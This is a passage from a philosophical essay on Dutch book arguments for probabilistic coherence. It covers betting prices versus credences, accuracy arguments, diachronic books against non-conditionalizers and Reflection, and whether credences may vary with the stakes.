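Armendt can limit his reply to small bets. He mentions a weaker assumption, that betting rates need only be constant within some suitable range of stakes. If the separate bets and the combined bet all fall within that range, his reply still works, and the agent's credences should add up there. This supports coherence within a context, but it gives no reason to add up bets from two contexts with different stakes, such as the teacher's conversation with her student and the radio quiz.

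Armendt also admits that his reply covers only one kind of violation. If the agent's credences were 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.7 in "A or B", she would value the pair of bets at more than the sum of its parts, and fear of compounded losses couldn't explain this. She would have to place extra value on the wider chance of winning, a little like someone who will pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that together cover the same risks. Armendt thinks plausible examples of this kind are harder to find, but he doesn't think the argument's existing assumptions rule them out.

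So Schick is right that the package principle is a separate assumption. It is reasonable for Christensen's simple agents, but that is a judgement about value, which doesn't follow from the Dutch book theorem.

### When the fair price is not the credence

A casino tosses a fair coin behind a screen and sells a bet that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Under the house rules, a clerk enters the customer's bet once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails. How much should a customer pay for each bet?

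| Coin | Bets entered | Net result at price x | Net result at 1/2 | Net result at 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 1 | 1 − x | +1/2 | +2/3 |
| Tails | 2 | −2x | −1 | −2/3 |

Her credence in heads is 1/2, so her expected result is ½(1 − x) + ½(−2x), or 1/2 − 3x/2. This is zero when x is 1/3. If she pays 1/2, the price that matches her credence, she loses 1/4 on average. She should therefore bet as though heads had a probability of 1/3, even though her credence in heads is still 1/2.

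A defender can fairly object that this is a gamble that wins 1 − x on heads and loses 2x on tails, not an ordinary bet, and that a credence of 1/2 gives the right answer for it. *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (Bradley and Leitgeb 2006) gives cases that are harder to redescribe, because the agent can't tell which of the bets in front of her are real.

In a case called Forgery, a fair coin has landed and someone offers you a bet on heads. If the coin landed tails, the money is real, but if it landed heads, someone has swapped your banknotes and the bookie's for perfect forgeries. You know this but can't tell the forgeries from real notes. You should refuse the bet at any odds, since you can only lose real money or win worthless paper. Yet the offer looks the same either way, so it gives you no evidence about the coin, and your credence in heads should stay at 1/2.

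In Hallucination, you receive two real offers of a bet on heads if the coin landed tails. If it landed heads, you receive one real offer and hallucinate another. When an offer comes, it is equally likely to be the first real offer after tails, the second real offer after tails, the real offer after heads, or the hallucinated offer after heads. At even odds with a stake of s, accepting is worth −s, −s, +s and 0 in these cases, so it loses you s/4 on average, even though you have again learned nothing about the coin.

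Bradley and Leitgeb devised these cases in response to Christopher Hitchcock's argument about the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, only if the coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2 or 1/3. Hitchcock pointed out that a credence of 1/2 lets a bookie guarantee her a loss. On Sunday, the bookie offers her an even bet of £15 on tails, and every time she wakes he offers an even bet of £10 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses £15 and wins £10. If it lands tails, she wins £15 and loses £10 twice. She loses £5 either way, and only a credence of 1/3 would protect her from a guaranteed loss.

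Bradley and Leitgeb accept that the bets guarantee a loss but deny that this shows Beauty's credence is irrational. The Tuesday bet exists only if it is a losing bet, so she should decline even odds on waking whether or not her credence is 1/2. They have shown that betting at one's credences can lead to a sure loss even when the credences are fine. This doesn't require them to have solved the Sleeping Beauty problem, and defenders of 1/3 have not been persuaded. In all three of their cases, the size or existence of the bet depends on the outcome, and the agent can't detect this from the offer. They would therefore add a condition excluding such bets to the "other things" that must be equal before a credence justifies the matching price.

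The weather example satisfies that clause, so their objection does not defend the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5. It matters more for agents whose prices change. Suppose the casino's customer also bets with a friend who records every bet once. She pays the friend 1/2 and the casino 1/3 for what looks like the same bet on heads. Her credence in heads is 1/2 throughout, and only her price varies with the context. But anyone who inferred her credences from her prices would think that she had become less confident of heads at the casino, without any new evidence. Similarly, if the teacher would pay 0.90 for a bet on "last section" in her office and only 0.70 during the quiz, we should check whether something about the quiz affects what the bet is worth before deciding that her credence has changed.

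De Finetti's definition rules out such a check. If a credence simply is a betting price, the casino's customer has a credence of 1/3 in heads even though she knows the coin is fair. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue against all definitions of this kind in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007). Their best-known example is a Zen monk who is more confident of some claims about the mountains in view than of others, but who has no preferences, so no bet appeals to him more than another. If such a monk is possible, a creature can have credences without having any betting prices. Eriksson and Hájek suggest treating degree of belief as a basic concept justified by its role in our theories, as other sciences treat some of their concepts.

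Once credences and prices are separate, an agent can also have incoherent credences and coherent prices. The weather agent could divide each of her credences by their sum before she trades, setting prices of about 0.545 and 0.455. These add up to 1, so no combination of the two weather bets guarantees her a loss, even though her credences are still 0.6 and 0.5. This rescaling doesn't always work, because prices for A, B and "A or B" can be incoherent even when the prices of each claim and its negation sum to 1. Where it does work, a defender has to say that her credences were already faulty before she corrected for them, but he has no guaranteed loss to cite as evidence.

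### What "guaranteed" means

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money in every possible case, so whether a set of bets qualifies depends on which cases count as possible. Anna Mahtani has pursued this question beyond the usual repairs to axiom 2, and she has changed her mind about what follows from it.

*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015) begins with a bookie who sees a list of an agent's credences and knows nothing else about the world. On this reading of the argument, she is incoherent if he can design bets that he knows will lose her money. That standard is too broad. Suppose Charlotte has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, but is only 0.8 confident that her credence is exactly 0.75. The bookie pays her £0.80 for a promise to pay him £1 if her credence in the claim about London is 0.75. He can see from his list that it is, so she is bound to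 lose £0.20. Yet it seems reasonable to be slightly unsure of one's exact credence.

To avoid this result, Mahtani borrowed a standard definition of logical consistency. A set of sentences is inconsistent if they can't all be true under any interpretation of their non-logical words. Similarly, Mahtani proposed, an agent is incoherent if they would accept bets that lose them money under every interpretation of the claims involved. Someone with credence 0.6 in "all whales are mammals" and 0.5 in its negation loses £0.10 even if "whales" means pencils. Charlotte isn't incoherent by this definition, because under some interpretations of "credence" the sentence about her credence is false and she keeps the £0.80. In *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, Pust argues that Mahtani's account doesn't undermine the Dutch books against agents like Charlotte.

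Mahtani is more sceptical in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, where she treats her earlier definition of a sure loss as only one reading among many. A sure loss could mean a loss in every metaphysically possible world. Anyone less than certain that George Orwell is Eric Blair then faces one, because the two names pick out the same man in every such world. It could instead mean a loss in every world where the agent has her actual credences, in which case Charlotte faces one. We could also settle the bets at each world by what someone living there would have reason to believe, so that the Orwell bet could pay out either way. Each reading has its own Dutch book theorem if we adjust the axioms to match, and different agents face a sure loss on each.

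Mahtani considers four ways a defender could use all these theorems. He could call an agent irrational if she counts as irrational on any reading. But one possible reading covers only the actual world, and on that reading everyone who isn't omniscient is irrational. He could require that an agent count as irrational on every reading, but Mahtani argues that no agent does if we allow all theoretically possible readings. He could give "irrational" a separate sense for each reading, but then the word would lose its meaning. Or he could choose the one correct reading. He would then have to explain why it is correct, and the only good answer seems to be that it picks out the agents who really are irrational. But then he has used his judgments about rationality to choose the theorem, so he can't use the theorem to justify those judgments. Mahtani concludes that Dutch book theorems can't justify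 any principle of rationality.

The weather agent is a favourable case for a defender of the betting argument. She loses 0.10 in every metaphysically possible world, in every world where she has her actual credences, and however we interpret the word "rain". To save her, a critic would have to allow something like an impossible world in which it both rains and doesn't rain, so that both of her bets win. Hardly anyone assessing her credences would count that as a case worth guarding against. So the different readings of a guaranteed loss don't seem to me to change the verdict on her. But they do mean that mathematics alone can't convince someone who doubts the verdict, because he can always ask why the impossible world doesn't count.

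The diagnostic reading has the same weakness, since it also needs a list of the possible cases before it can treat two options as one. But Mahtani leaves room for a more modest view, on which being open to a Dutch book and being irrational help to define each other. A Dutch book could then illustrate a fault in someone's credences without independently proving it.

### Coherence without bets

The accuracy argument is a defense of the axioms that doesn't mention money. Joyce introduced it in this form in 1998, and later writers have simplified and extended it. Its premise is that a credence is better the closer it is to the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false claim as 0. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth.

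With this measure, the main result has two parts:

1. If an agent's credences violate the axioms, some other set of credences that obeys them is more accurate in every possible world.
2. If her credences obey the axioms, no other set is more accurate in every possible world.

Credences that some alternative beats in every world are "accuracy-dominated". The credences 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain are dominated by 0.55 and 0.45, which is the nearest coherent pair:

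| What happens | Squared error of 0.6 and 0.5 | Squared error of 0.55 and 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.410 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |
| No rain | 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.610 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The agent can work this out without looking at the sky. The improvement is small but certain, and it doesn't depend on whether anybody offers her a bet or on what she wants.

For the second part, consider an agent with credence p in some claim who considers switching to credence q. Given her credence p, the expected squared error of q is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². That is smallest when q equals p. So if her credences are coherent, she expects every alternative to do worse, and no alternative can beat hers in every world. This is why no alternative dominates either of the teacher's two sets of credences, 0.9 and 0.1 in her office and 0.7 and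 0.3 on the radio.

The objection from prices doesn't apply to the accuracy argument, which uses no prices. The monk's credences can be more or less accurate even if he would never bet. But the argument's result depends on how often we score each credence. If we scored the casino customer's credence in heads once after heads and twice after tails, as the clerk does with her bets, her expected error would again be lowest at 1/3. Scoring each credence once avoids this, and there is little reason to score differently outside cases like Sleeping Beauty.

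The accuracy argument also escapes at least the original form of Schick's objection, because it assumes nothing about the value of a pair of bets. It does add up errors across different claims, so someone could ask why inaccuracy should be additive when value needn't be. That question seems less pressing, because errors aren't goods that an agent might want more or less of in combination. But adding them is still a choice about how to measure inaccuracy.

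Hájek (2008), in *Arguments For—Or Against—Probabilism?*, counts the accuracy argument among four arguments for the axioms that he considers invalid as they stand. Each starts from a theorem that if your credences aren't probabilities, something reflects badly on your rationality. The mirror-image objection is that this doesn't tell us whether people whose credences are probabilities have the same problem. With squared error, the second part of the result answers this objection, because coherent credences are never dominated. An incoherent agent's credences dominate some even worse ones, but so do a coherent agent's. The accuracy argument therefore escapes the objection if both parts of the result hold for the chosen measure of inaccuracy, and its defenders have to explain why we should use such a measure.

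Accuracy may also conflict with other things we want from credences. Suppose the weather agent knows that the objective chance of rain is 0.6. She would presumably be wrong to change her credence in rain to 0.55, even though the pair 0.55 and 0.45 would be more accurate than her present credences whether or not it rains. The obvious correction is to keep 0.6 and lower her credence in no rain to 0.4. But this pair doesn't dominate her present credences, because if it doesn't rain, its squared error is 0.72, compared with 0.61 for her present credences. A defender can answer that domination shows only that something is wrong with her credences, not which coherent credences she should adopt.

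As Mahtani notes, her objection applies equally to the accuracy argument, because "more accurate in every possible world" depends on a list of possible worlds, just as "loses in every possible world" does. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 that Orwell is Blair. On one list, a credence of 1 is more accurate in every world, with a squared error of 0 instead of 0.01. On another list, which includes a world where the two names belong to different men, 0.9 might have been the more accurate credence.

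## Bets made at different times

A trader can profit from the teacher's two prices only by dealing with her twice, before the phone rings and after. His profit therefore counts against her only if a diachronic book, a set of bets made at different times that together guarantee a loss, can reveal irrationality. Some philosophers who accept the betting argument for the probability axioms doubt that it can. The standard example of a diachronic book is David Lewis's, against people who plan not to conditionalize. Paul Teller published it in 1973 and credited Lewis.

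### Lewis's book

The agent again has credence 0.6 in rain, 0.5 that the barometer will fall overnight, and 0.8 in rain given that it falls. This time she plans to ignore the barometer and keep her credence in rain at 0.6 instead of conditionalizing. Her credences obey the probability axioms both tonight and tomorrow.

In the evening, the trader sells her two bets. The first costs 0.80 and pays 1 if it rains, with a full refund if the barometer doesn't fall. The second costs 0.10 and pays 0.20 if the barometer falls. Both prices are fair by her credences. In the morning, if the barometer has fallen, he offers to buy back the first bet for 0.60, which by then she also considers fair.

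| Overnight | Bet on rain, bought | Bet on rain, sold back | Side bet | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barometer falls | −0.80 | +0.60 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Barometer doesn't fall | 0 (refund) | no trade | −0.10 | −0.10 |

It doesn't matter whether it rains, because by then she no longer owns a bet on rain. Buying at 0.80 and selling at 0.60 costs her 0.20, but only if the barometer falls. The side bet spreads this loss so that she loses money whether or not the barometer falls.

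Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives the general formula for the loss. If an agent has credence d in E and credence n in H given E, and will have credence r in H after learning E, the trader can make her lose d × (n − r). If r is greater than n, he takes the other side of every bet and she loses d × (r − n). Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, showing that no trader can guarantee a loss for someone who obeys the probability axioms and conditionalizes.

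The trader has to choose his side in the evening, so he needs to know in advance which way her new credence will depart from the rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Bas van Fraassen concluded that the book works only against someone who has already settled on a deviant way of updating. If the agent had no plan and happened to wake up with credence 0.6, the trader could not have guaranteed himself a profit. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, likewise notes that a trader can't guarantee a profit against someone who picks her new credences at random. At most, then, the book counts against predictable departures from the rule. This is a problem for anyone who thinks bad updating is irrational because it exposes the agent to a sure loss, since updating at random hardly seems better.

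Gallow also describes a sure loss that doesn't come from any mistake by the bettor. Someone with credence 0.6 in a claim buys a bet on it for 0.60. She then gets evidence against it, her credence drops to 0.4, and she buys a bet on its negation for 0.60. She has paid 1.20 for two bets that will together return exactly 1. But a trader who knew no more than she did couldn't have planned this, because the evidence might have raised her credence instead. A diachronic book needs a strategy that the trader can specify at the start and that will work however things turn out.

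There is such a strategy against the teacher if her shift is predictable. Suppose she knows that her credence in "last section" will drop from 0.9 to 0.7 if the radio station calls, and she doesn't regard the call as evidence about Ramsey's essay. Her credence that the station will call is 0.1. The trader sells her a bet on "last section" for 0.90, with a refund if the station doesn't call, and a side bet that costs 0.02 and pays 0.20 if it does. If the station calls, he buys back the main bet for 0.70. She loses 0.02 either way. This is Lewis's book with a phone call in place of the barometer, so if his book proves that an agent is irrational, this one seems to prove that the teacher is too.

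### Trusting one's future self

In 1984, van Fraassen used the same method to argue for a principle he called Reflection. Under this principle, your credence in a claim, given that your credence in it at some later time will be r, should be r. If you obey Reflection, you treat your future self as an expert. Your present credence in any claim is the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think you are to have each.

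Reflection is often sensible. If you were sure that tomorrow's evidence would make you 0.9 confident of something, it would be odd to wait until tomorrow to become that confident. But Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will soon be on it, Reflection requires you to be 0.99 confident now that you will be able to fly.

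A trader can guarantee a loss for anyone who sensibly refuses to follow this advice. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that her coffee contains the drug LSQ, and credence only 0.01 that she will be able to fly given that she becomes 0.99 confident of it. She sells the trader a bet on flying for 0.01, which she will refund if her credence doesn't rise to 0.99. She also pays him 0.49 for a side bet that returns 0.98 if it does rise. If the drug takes effect, she willingly buys back the bet on flying for 0.99. She loses 0.98 on that bet and gains 0.49 on the side bet, so she loses 0.49 overall. If there was no drug, she loses the 0.49 she paid for the side bet.

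Forgetting causes the same problem. In Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this meal, remembering only that you have spaghetti about one night in ten. Your future credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.1, but this is no reason to doubt what is on your plate now. Frank Arntzenius showed that the threat of forgetting can cause the problem even if you forget nothing. You travel to Shangri-la by a mountain road, knowing that if you had gone by sea, your guardians would have replaced your memories of the sea with false memories of the mountains. When you arrive, you will remember the mountains, but your credence that you saw them will be only 1/2, since you would have the same memories either way. While you are still on the mountain road, you should be certain that you are there.

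In these cases, violating Reflection is the reasonable response to evidence about one's future credences, so vulnerability to a diachronic book doesn't always reveal irrationality. A defender of Lewis's argument therefore has to explain why Lewis's book is evidence of irrationality when van Fraassen's isn't, or else stop using diachronic books as evidence of irrationality.

### Two people with one loss

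Christensen, as Briggs reports his view, denies that a guaranteed loss on bets made at different times shows irrationality. Suppose a husband has credence 0.9 in rain and his wife has credence 0.7. A trader can sell the husband a bet that pays 1 if it rains for 0.90 and buy an identical bet from the wife for 0.70, so the couple loses 0.20 whatever the weather. This doesn't show that either of them is irrational, because there is no general requirement that two people's credences fit together. Christensen thinks the same is true of one person's credences at two times. On his view, someone who believes something and later changes their mind is not inconsistent, as they would be if they believed it and its negation at the same time.

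If the couple share a bank account, they have a reason to coordinate their bets, perhaps by agreeing that neither will bet without asking the other. But sharing an account doesn't give either of them a reason to change their opinion about the rain. Similarly, the teacher might have good financial reasons to avoid dealing with the same trader in both contexts, even if neither of her credences is mistaken.

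Briggs thinks the analogy goes too far. People reason and make plans over time, and they couldn't do so if their earlier and later beliefs were as unrelated as those of two strangers. A requirement of coherence over time should let people change their minds, but rule out policies for changing them that look senseless given what they now believe. Briggs thinks conditionalization meets both conditions.

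This is a good objection to treating every change of mind like a disagreement between strangers. It explains why the teacher looks worse than the married couple. When she answers the student, she already knows the phone call might come, and she can ask herself what she ought to believe if it does. If she thinks the call would tell her nothing about the essay, she has no reason at that moment to approve of a policy of becoming less confident when it comes. The objection doesn't show that conditionalization is the only way to keep a person's beliefs connected, or that a trader's profit is what makes senseless policies irrational.

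### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs separates Lewis's book from van Fraassen's by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because her beliefs can't all be true. Someone who believes that she has such a pair of beliefs is not incoherent, since people do sometimes contradict themselves and she may have good evidence that she does. She must be wrong about either the claim or what she believes, but Briggs calls this self-doubt and considers it much less serious.

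To tell whether a book reveals incoherence or only self-doubt, Briggs holds fixed the bets that the agent's actual credences support and checks how they would have turned out in other possible worlds, including worlds where she had different credences. If the bets lose in every such world, she is incoherent. Suppose there was no LSQ in the coffee. Her credence in flying never rises, so she never has reason to buy back the bet on flying, and the only bets to consider are the two from before the drug could take effect. In a world where the coffee did contain LSQ and she still couldn't fly, those two bets would have earned her 0.50, with 0.01 from the bet on flying and 0.49 from the side bet, so this book reveals only self-doubt. Lewis's book reveals incoherence, provided that the agent never mistakes her evidence, because whatever she learns, the bets lose in every world where it is true.

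Reflection survives only in a qualified form. You should defer to your future credence if you are certain that you will reach it by conditionalizing on true evidence. Otherwise, you should correct for the error you expect. Briggs takes an example from Maher in which you are 90 per cent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that if he says "heads", you will become certain of heads, even though he may be guessing. Your present credence in heads, conditional on your becoming certain of heads, should be 0.95, which is the sum of 0.9 for the chance that he knows and 0.05 for the chance that he guesses correctly.

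One of Briggs's own cases most resembles a change of context. An agnostic is considering a PhD at William James University, where all the professors think that people can choose what to believe, and she expects that studying there will make her 0.9 confident that God exists. If she thinks studying there will corrupt her standards, she can ignore this prediction. If she thinks it will teach her to recognize a kind of evidence she now misses, she should defer to her future self now. If she expects some of each, she should correct her future credence only in part.

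The teacher faces the same choice about the radio quiz. She might think that the pressure will make her more careful, so that 0.7 is what her evidence supports. In that case she should give the student 0.7 as well. Or she might attribute the drop to nerves and keep her 0.9. On Briggs's account she can't regard 0.9 and 0.7 as equally good responses to the same evidence, because her credence wouldn't change if she were sure of conditionalizing in both contexts and learned nothing relevant in between. So on this account she isn't irrational for predicting the drop, but that doesn't show that the drop itself is rational.

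In *Diachronic Dutch Books*, Mahtani objects that Briggs's test sometimes wrongly counts self-doubt as incoherence. Rescorla explains the difficulty and agrees with her in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. Suppose the coffee drinker will certainly know later whether her credence in flying has risen to 0.99. If the coffee was harmless, she will learn that her credence hasn't risen. Briggs's test covers only worlds where what she learns is true, which now excludes the worlds where she would have made 0.50. She loses 0.49 in every remaining world, so the test classifies her as incoherent. But we have only added that she will know her own credence, and this doesn't make it any less sensible to distrust the drug.

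### What the trader has to know

Another objection to van Fraassen's Dutch book is that the trader knows too much. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that in the spaghetti case, the agent must also have forgotten her original bets, since otherwise she could use them to work out what she had for dinner. The trader is then exploiting information that she has lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this objection doesn't work for LSQ, which leaves the agent's memory intact.

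Rescorla's more general objection is that van Fraassen's strategy requires the trader to find out whether the agent's credence has risen to 0.99. Suppose it has, but he mistakenly thinks that it hasn't. He won't offer to sell back the bet on flying, and if she can't fly, she will keep her 0.50. So she isn't certain to lose unless we assume that the trader can read her credences infallibly. One might reply that she surely knows her own credences, and that it is only fair to let the trader know them too. Rescorla denies that people have such perfect access to their own minds. For example, a lawyer who is privately confident that his client is guilty may have convinced himself that he thinks otherwise.

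Lewis's book also seems to depend on nobody making mistakes. Suppose the agent and the trader both think the barometer has fallen when it hasn't. She sells him a bet on rain for 0.60, and if the day stays dry, she ends up 0.50 ahead. Rescorla shows that the trader can repair the book. In the morning, whatever the barometer seems to show, he offers her 0.60 for a bet on rain that he can return for a refund if the barometer didn't in fact fall. If she thinks it fell, this price is fair by her credences. If she is certain it didn't, she expects to refund his money and lose nothing. She then loses 0.10 in every case, even when both of them are mistaken about the barometer.

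Van Fraassen's Dutch book can't be repaired this way, because Skyrms's converse result still holds when people can be certain of falsehoods. An agent who obeys the axioms and conditionalizes on whatever she becomes certain of is safe from any sure loss of this kind, even if she violates Reflection. Rescorla concludes that violating Reflection doesn't by itself expose anyone to a sure loss, and leaves open whether Lewis's argument succeeds. Mahtani also rejects the Dutch book against Reflection and leaves the question about conditionalization open, but she argues by varying the meanings of the sentences people bet on. Rescorla objects that people bet on definite claims, so what those sentences might have meant is irrelevant.

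His argument relies heavily on human fallibility. He grants that there may be a sound book against an agent who violates Reflection and cannot be wrong about her own future credences. This doesn't worry him, because no such agents exist and they would be very unlike us. But it is hard to see why knowing her future credences perfectly should oblige an agent to trust those caused by a drug.

The trader can also make a book against the coffee drinker without knowing anything about her later credences. He can make the bets depend on whether the coffee contained LSQ, and let both of them read the result of a laboratory test before the final bet. She now thinks that a positive result would be no evidence that she can fly, but she can predict that after a positive result she will be 0.99 confident that she can. This departs from conditionalization, so Lewis's book applies to her. The fault, if there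 is one, lies in what the drug will do to her later. Her present credences may not need to change, and she can't prevent the later fault by thinking harder now. So even a book like Lewis's doesn't show that the agent was irrational when she placed the first bets.

The teacher's position depends on how visible her change of context is. A trader can hear the phone ring as well as she can, so he doesn't need to know what she is thinking, and Rescorla's objection doesn't protect her. If her credence instead drops because she has silently thought of another possibility, the trader has no public event to bet on. He would have to detect the change in her, and might get it wrong.

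### What else she might have learned

Lewis's theorem assumes that the claims the agent might learn form a partition, so exactly one of them is true. Gallow argues that the result depends on this assumption. If the claims can overlap, conditionalizing can itself expose an agent to a sure loss.

The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a television game show, is an example. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The contestant picks door 2, and the host, who knows where the car is, then opens door 1 or door 3 to show that it isn't there. At first, her credence that the car is behind door 2 is 1/3. It rises to 1/2 if she conditionalizes on either "the car isn't behind door 1" or "the car isn't behind door 3". So whichever door the host opens, a trader can buy a bet on door 2 from her for 1/3 beforehand and sell it back to her for 1/2 afterwards, which guarantees her a loss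 of 1/6. The two claims overlap because both are true if the car is behind door 2.

The usual remedy is to conditionalize on the fuller claim that the host opened door 3. He could open only one door, so the claims about which door he opened form a partition, and if he chooses at random when he has a choice, the contestant's credence that she first picked the winning door stays at 1/3. But Gallow points out that some models of an agent don't allow this. A model might include an agent's credences about how a die landed but not about what she learns about it, and then Lewis's theorem gives her no reason to conditionalize.

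Gallow concludes more broadly that the diachronic arguments for conditionalization are invalid. On Gallow's view, if it is irrational to be open to a sure loss, then the right response to evidence depends partly on what else the agent might have learned. But conditionalization, as usually understood, makes the response depend only on her earlier credences and what she actually learned.

This result is awkward for anyone who uses sure losses to argue against context-dependent credences, because avoiding such losses can require a person to respond differently to the same evidence in different settings. A defender of that argument can answer that the settings differ in something relevant to the truth, such as how the host chooses a door. The teacher can't say this about the quiz, because the prize has no bearing on where Ramsey mentioned toadstools.

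### Declining the first bet

Isaac Levi and Maher argued that a diachronic book doesn't work against an agent who thinks ahead. When the trader offers the agent his evening bets, she can see that she will sell back the bet on rain for 0.60 if the barometer falls, and that the whole series will cost her 0.10. So she should refuse the first bets, even if they look fair on their own. The same advice would protect the teacher, who can keep her credence of 0.9 and still refuse to pay 0.90 to anyone who might reach her during the quiz.

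Skyrms answered Levi and Maher in 1993, and Briggs finds his reply compelling. Foresight may not be enough to protect the agent from a sure loss, because the trader can charge her for leaving her alone. Suppose he tells her in the evening that if the barometer falls, he will offer to buy a bet on rain from her for 0.60 in the morning. She knows that she will accept. By her evening credences, that bet will be worth 0.80 if the barometer falls, so she expects the deal to cost her 0.20 with probability 0.5, or 0.10 on average. She would therefore rather pay him 0.05 now to call it off. If she pays, she loses 0.05 for certain, and she does so because she foresees the morning trade. Someone who planned to conditionalize would pay nothing, because she would turn down 0.60 in the morning.

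But such a payment isn't always irrational. The coffee drinker might sensibly pay a friend to keep her wallet until the drug wears off, even though a person with no fear of LSQ would save the money. She is insuring herself against a mistake she can't otherwise prevent. But if the agent with the barometer can simply decide to take it seriously, her payment looks foolish, because she is paying to protect herself from her own policy.

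So it matters whether the agent plans her later credence or merely predicts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of Lewis's Dutch book places the tension in the evening, when the agent has credence 0.8 in rain given a falling barometer, but also has a rule that would set her credence in rain to 0.6 if the barometer fell. If she has adopted this rule, she accepts two conflicting things at the same time. If she only predicts that she will end up at 0.6, as she might predict the effects of a drug, she needn't endorse her later credence.

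### Rationality at a single time

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss go further than Christensen. Both argued in 2015 that the basic requirements of rationality apply only to a person at a single time, a view often called time-slice rationality. On this view, what you ought to believe now depends on your present state of mind, including what you now remember. Your past credences matter only as part of your present evidence, much as other people's opinions do. Hedden compares a person who loses money through a series of bets, each reasonable when she makes it, to a group whose members each act reasonably but end up worse off together. In his view, the whole series was never one of her options, so she never made an irrational choice.

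On this view, Lewis's book does not show how credences should change. The view also handles forgetting well, since someone who no longer remembers the spaghetti should believe what her remaining evidence supports. Bob Beddor compares changes of context to memory loss. But the view seems to rule out criticizing someone whose opinions swing back and forth for no reason, as long as those opinions are coherent at each moment.

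Hedden can avoid this problem by adding that a given body of evidence supports only one credence in any claim. If so, a person whose credence changes while her evidence stays the same must be wrong at one time or another, and her mistake at that time has nothing to do with how she thought before. The teacher's credences of 0.9 and 0.7 then can't both be right if her evidence is the same in both contexts. Someone who thinks that the evidence permits a range of credences can accept both. So if we treat her two contexts like two people, she may still be open to criticism, but the criticism has to say which credence is wrong, and why, without mentioning the bet she bought earlier.

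Her contexts do share more than the husband and wife do. On the phone, she will remember what she told the student and still own any bet she bought from the trader, and she can decide beforehand how to think when the phone rings. If she has decided that a call should not change her opinion about the essay, she breaks a commitment when she later hesitates. But her credence of 0.9 isn't such a decision unless it was meant to hold during the quiz as well, and someone who thinks that belief depends on context will say that it wasn't.

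## The case that credences must not vary with the stakes

The teacher in Armendt's example became less confident on the phone because she could win a trip. Some philosophers think a rational agent's credences would never change for this reason. They accept stake-invariance, the requirement that a credence not vary with what the agent stands to gain or lose. They argue for it with a Dutch book in which the stakes change between two bets.

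The argument comes from a debate about pragmatic encroachment, the thesis that practical considerations can directly affect whether a person has knowledge, or which beliefs and degrees of confidence would be rational for her, even if those considerations are not evidence about the matter. Schroeder (2017), in *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment*, illustrates it with an example adapted from Jason Stanley. Hannah drives past her bank on a Friday afternoon and sees long lines inside. She remembers that it was open on a Saturday a few weeks ago. If she has no bills to pay, it seems rational for her to believe that the bank will be open tomorrow and to go home. If her mortgage payment is due on Sunday and she is close to foreclosure, that belief seems less reasonable, although her memory is just as good.

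Many philosophers accept that knowledge or belief can depend on the stakes. In *Knowledge, Bets and Interests*, for instance, Weatherson (2012) argues that knowledge can't play its role in decision theory unless it depends on the knower's interests. Most of these philosophers don't extend the idea to credence, and Schroeder thinks they are right not to.

The philosophers who use a Dutch book here have different targets. Daniel Greco, in *Probability and Prodigality* (2013), argues against the view that everything we know has probability 1. Combined with ordinary decision theory, that view seems to have implausible consequences for choice, and Greco rejects the reply that people lose knowledge when the stakes rise. Katherine Rubin, in *Total Pragmatic Encroachment and Epistemic Permissiveness* (2015), rejects the view that every epistemic notion depends on a person's interests. According to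 Beddor's *Shifty Evidence and Shifty Books*, both think that such views leave agents open to diachronic books because the agents would fail to conditionalize. Schroeder argues directly against stake-sensitive credences, and credits Baron Reed with a similar 2012 argument about all-or-nothing belief.

### Hannah's two tickets

Gao (2022), in *Should credence be sensitive to practical factors?*, gives a numerical version of the argument, then defends stake-sensitive credences on other grounds. The bettor is again called Hannah. Her credence in a claim p is 0.8 when little is at stake, but a very large bet lowers it to 0.6.

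| Ticket on offer | Credence in p | Worth to Hannah | Price | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 if p | 0.8 | $4 | $4 | buys |
| $5 if not-p | 0.8 | $1 | $2 | declines |
| $5,000 if p | 0.6 | $3,000 | $4,000 | declines |
| $5 if not-p | 0.6 | $2 | $2 | buys |

She has spent $6 on two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $5, so she loses $1 whether or not p is true. She turns down the large ticket, so it costs her nothing, but the offer made her willing to buy a ticket she had just refused.

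Suppose an agent buys a bet on p when her credence in p is a, and later buys a bet against p when her credence in p has fallen to b. She pays a + (1 − b) and gets back 1, so she loses a − b per unit. Buying the second bet is equivalent to selling the first one back at b. Hannah loses 5 × (0.8 − 0.6), or $1. If the stakes then fall and her credence returns to 0.8, the trader can take another dollar the same way.

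As in Lewis's Dutch book, the trader has to know which way the agent's credence will move. Gao thinks high stakes tend to move people's credences towards 0.5. If so, a trader who knows that someone's ordinary credence is above 0.5 should sell her a bet before the stakes rise and buy it back afterwards.

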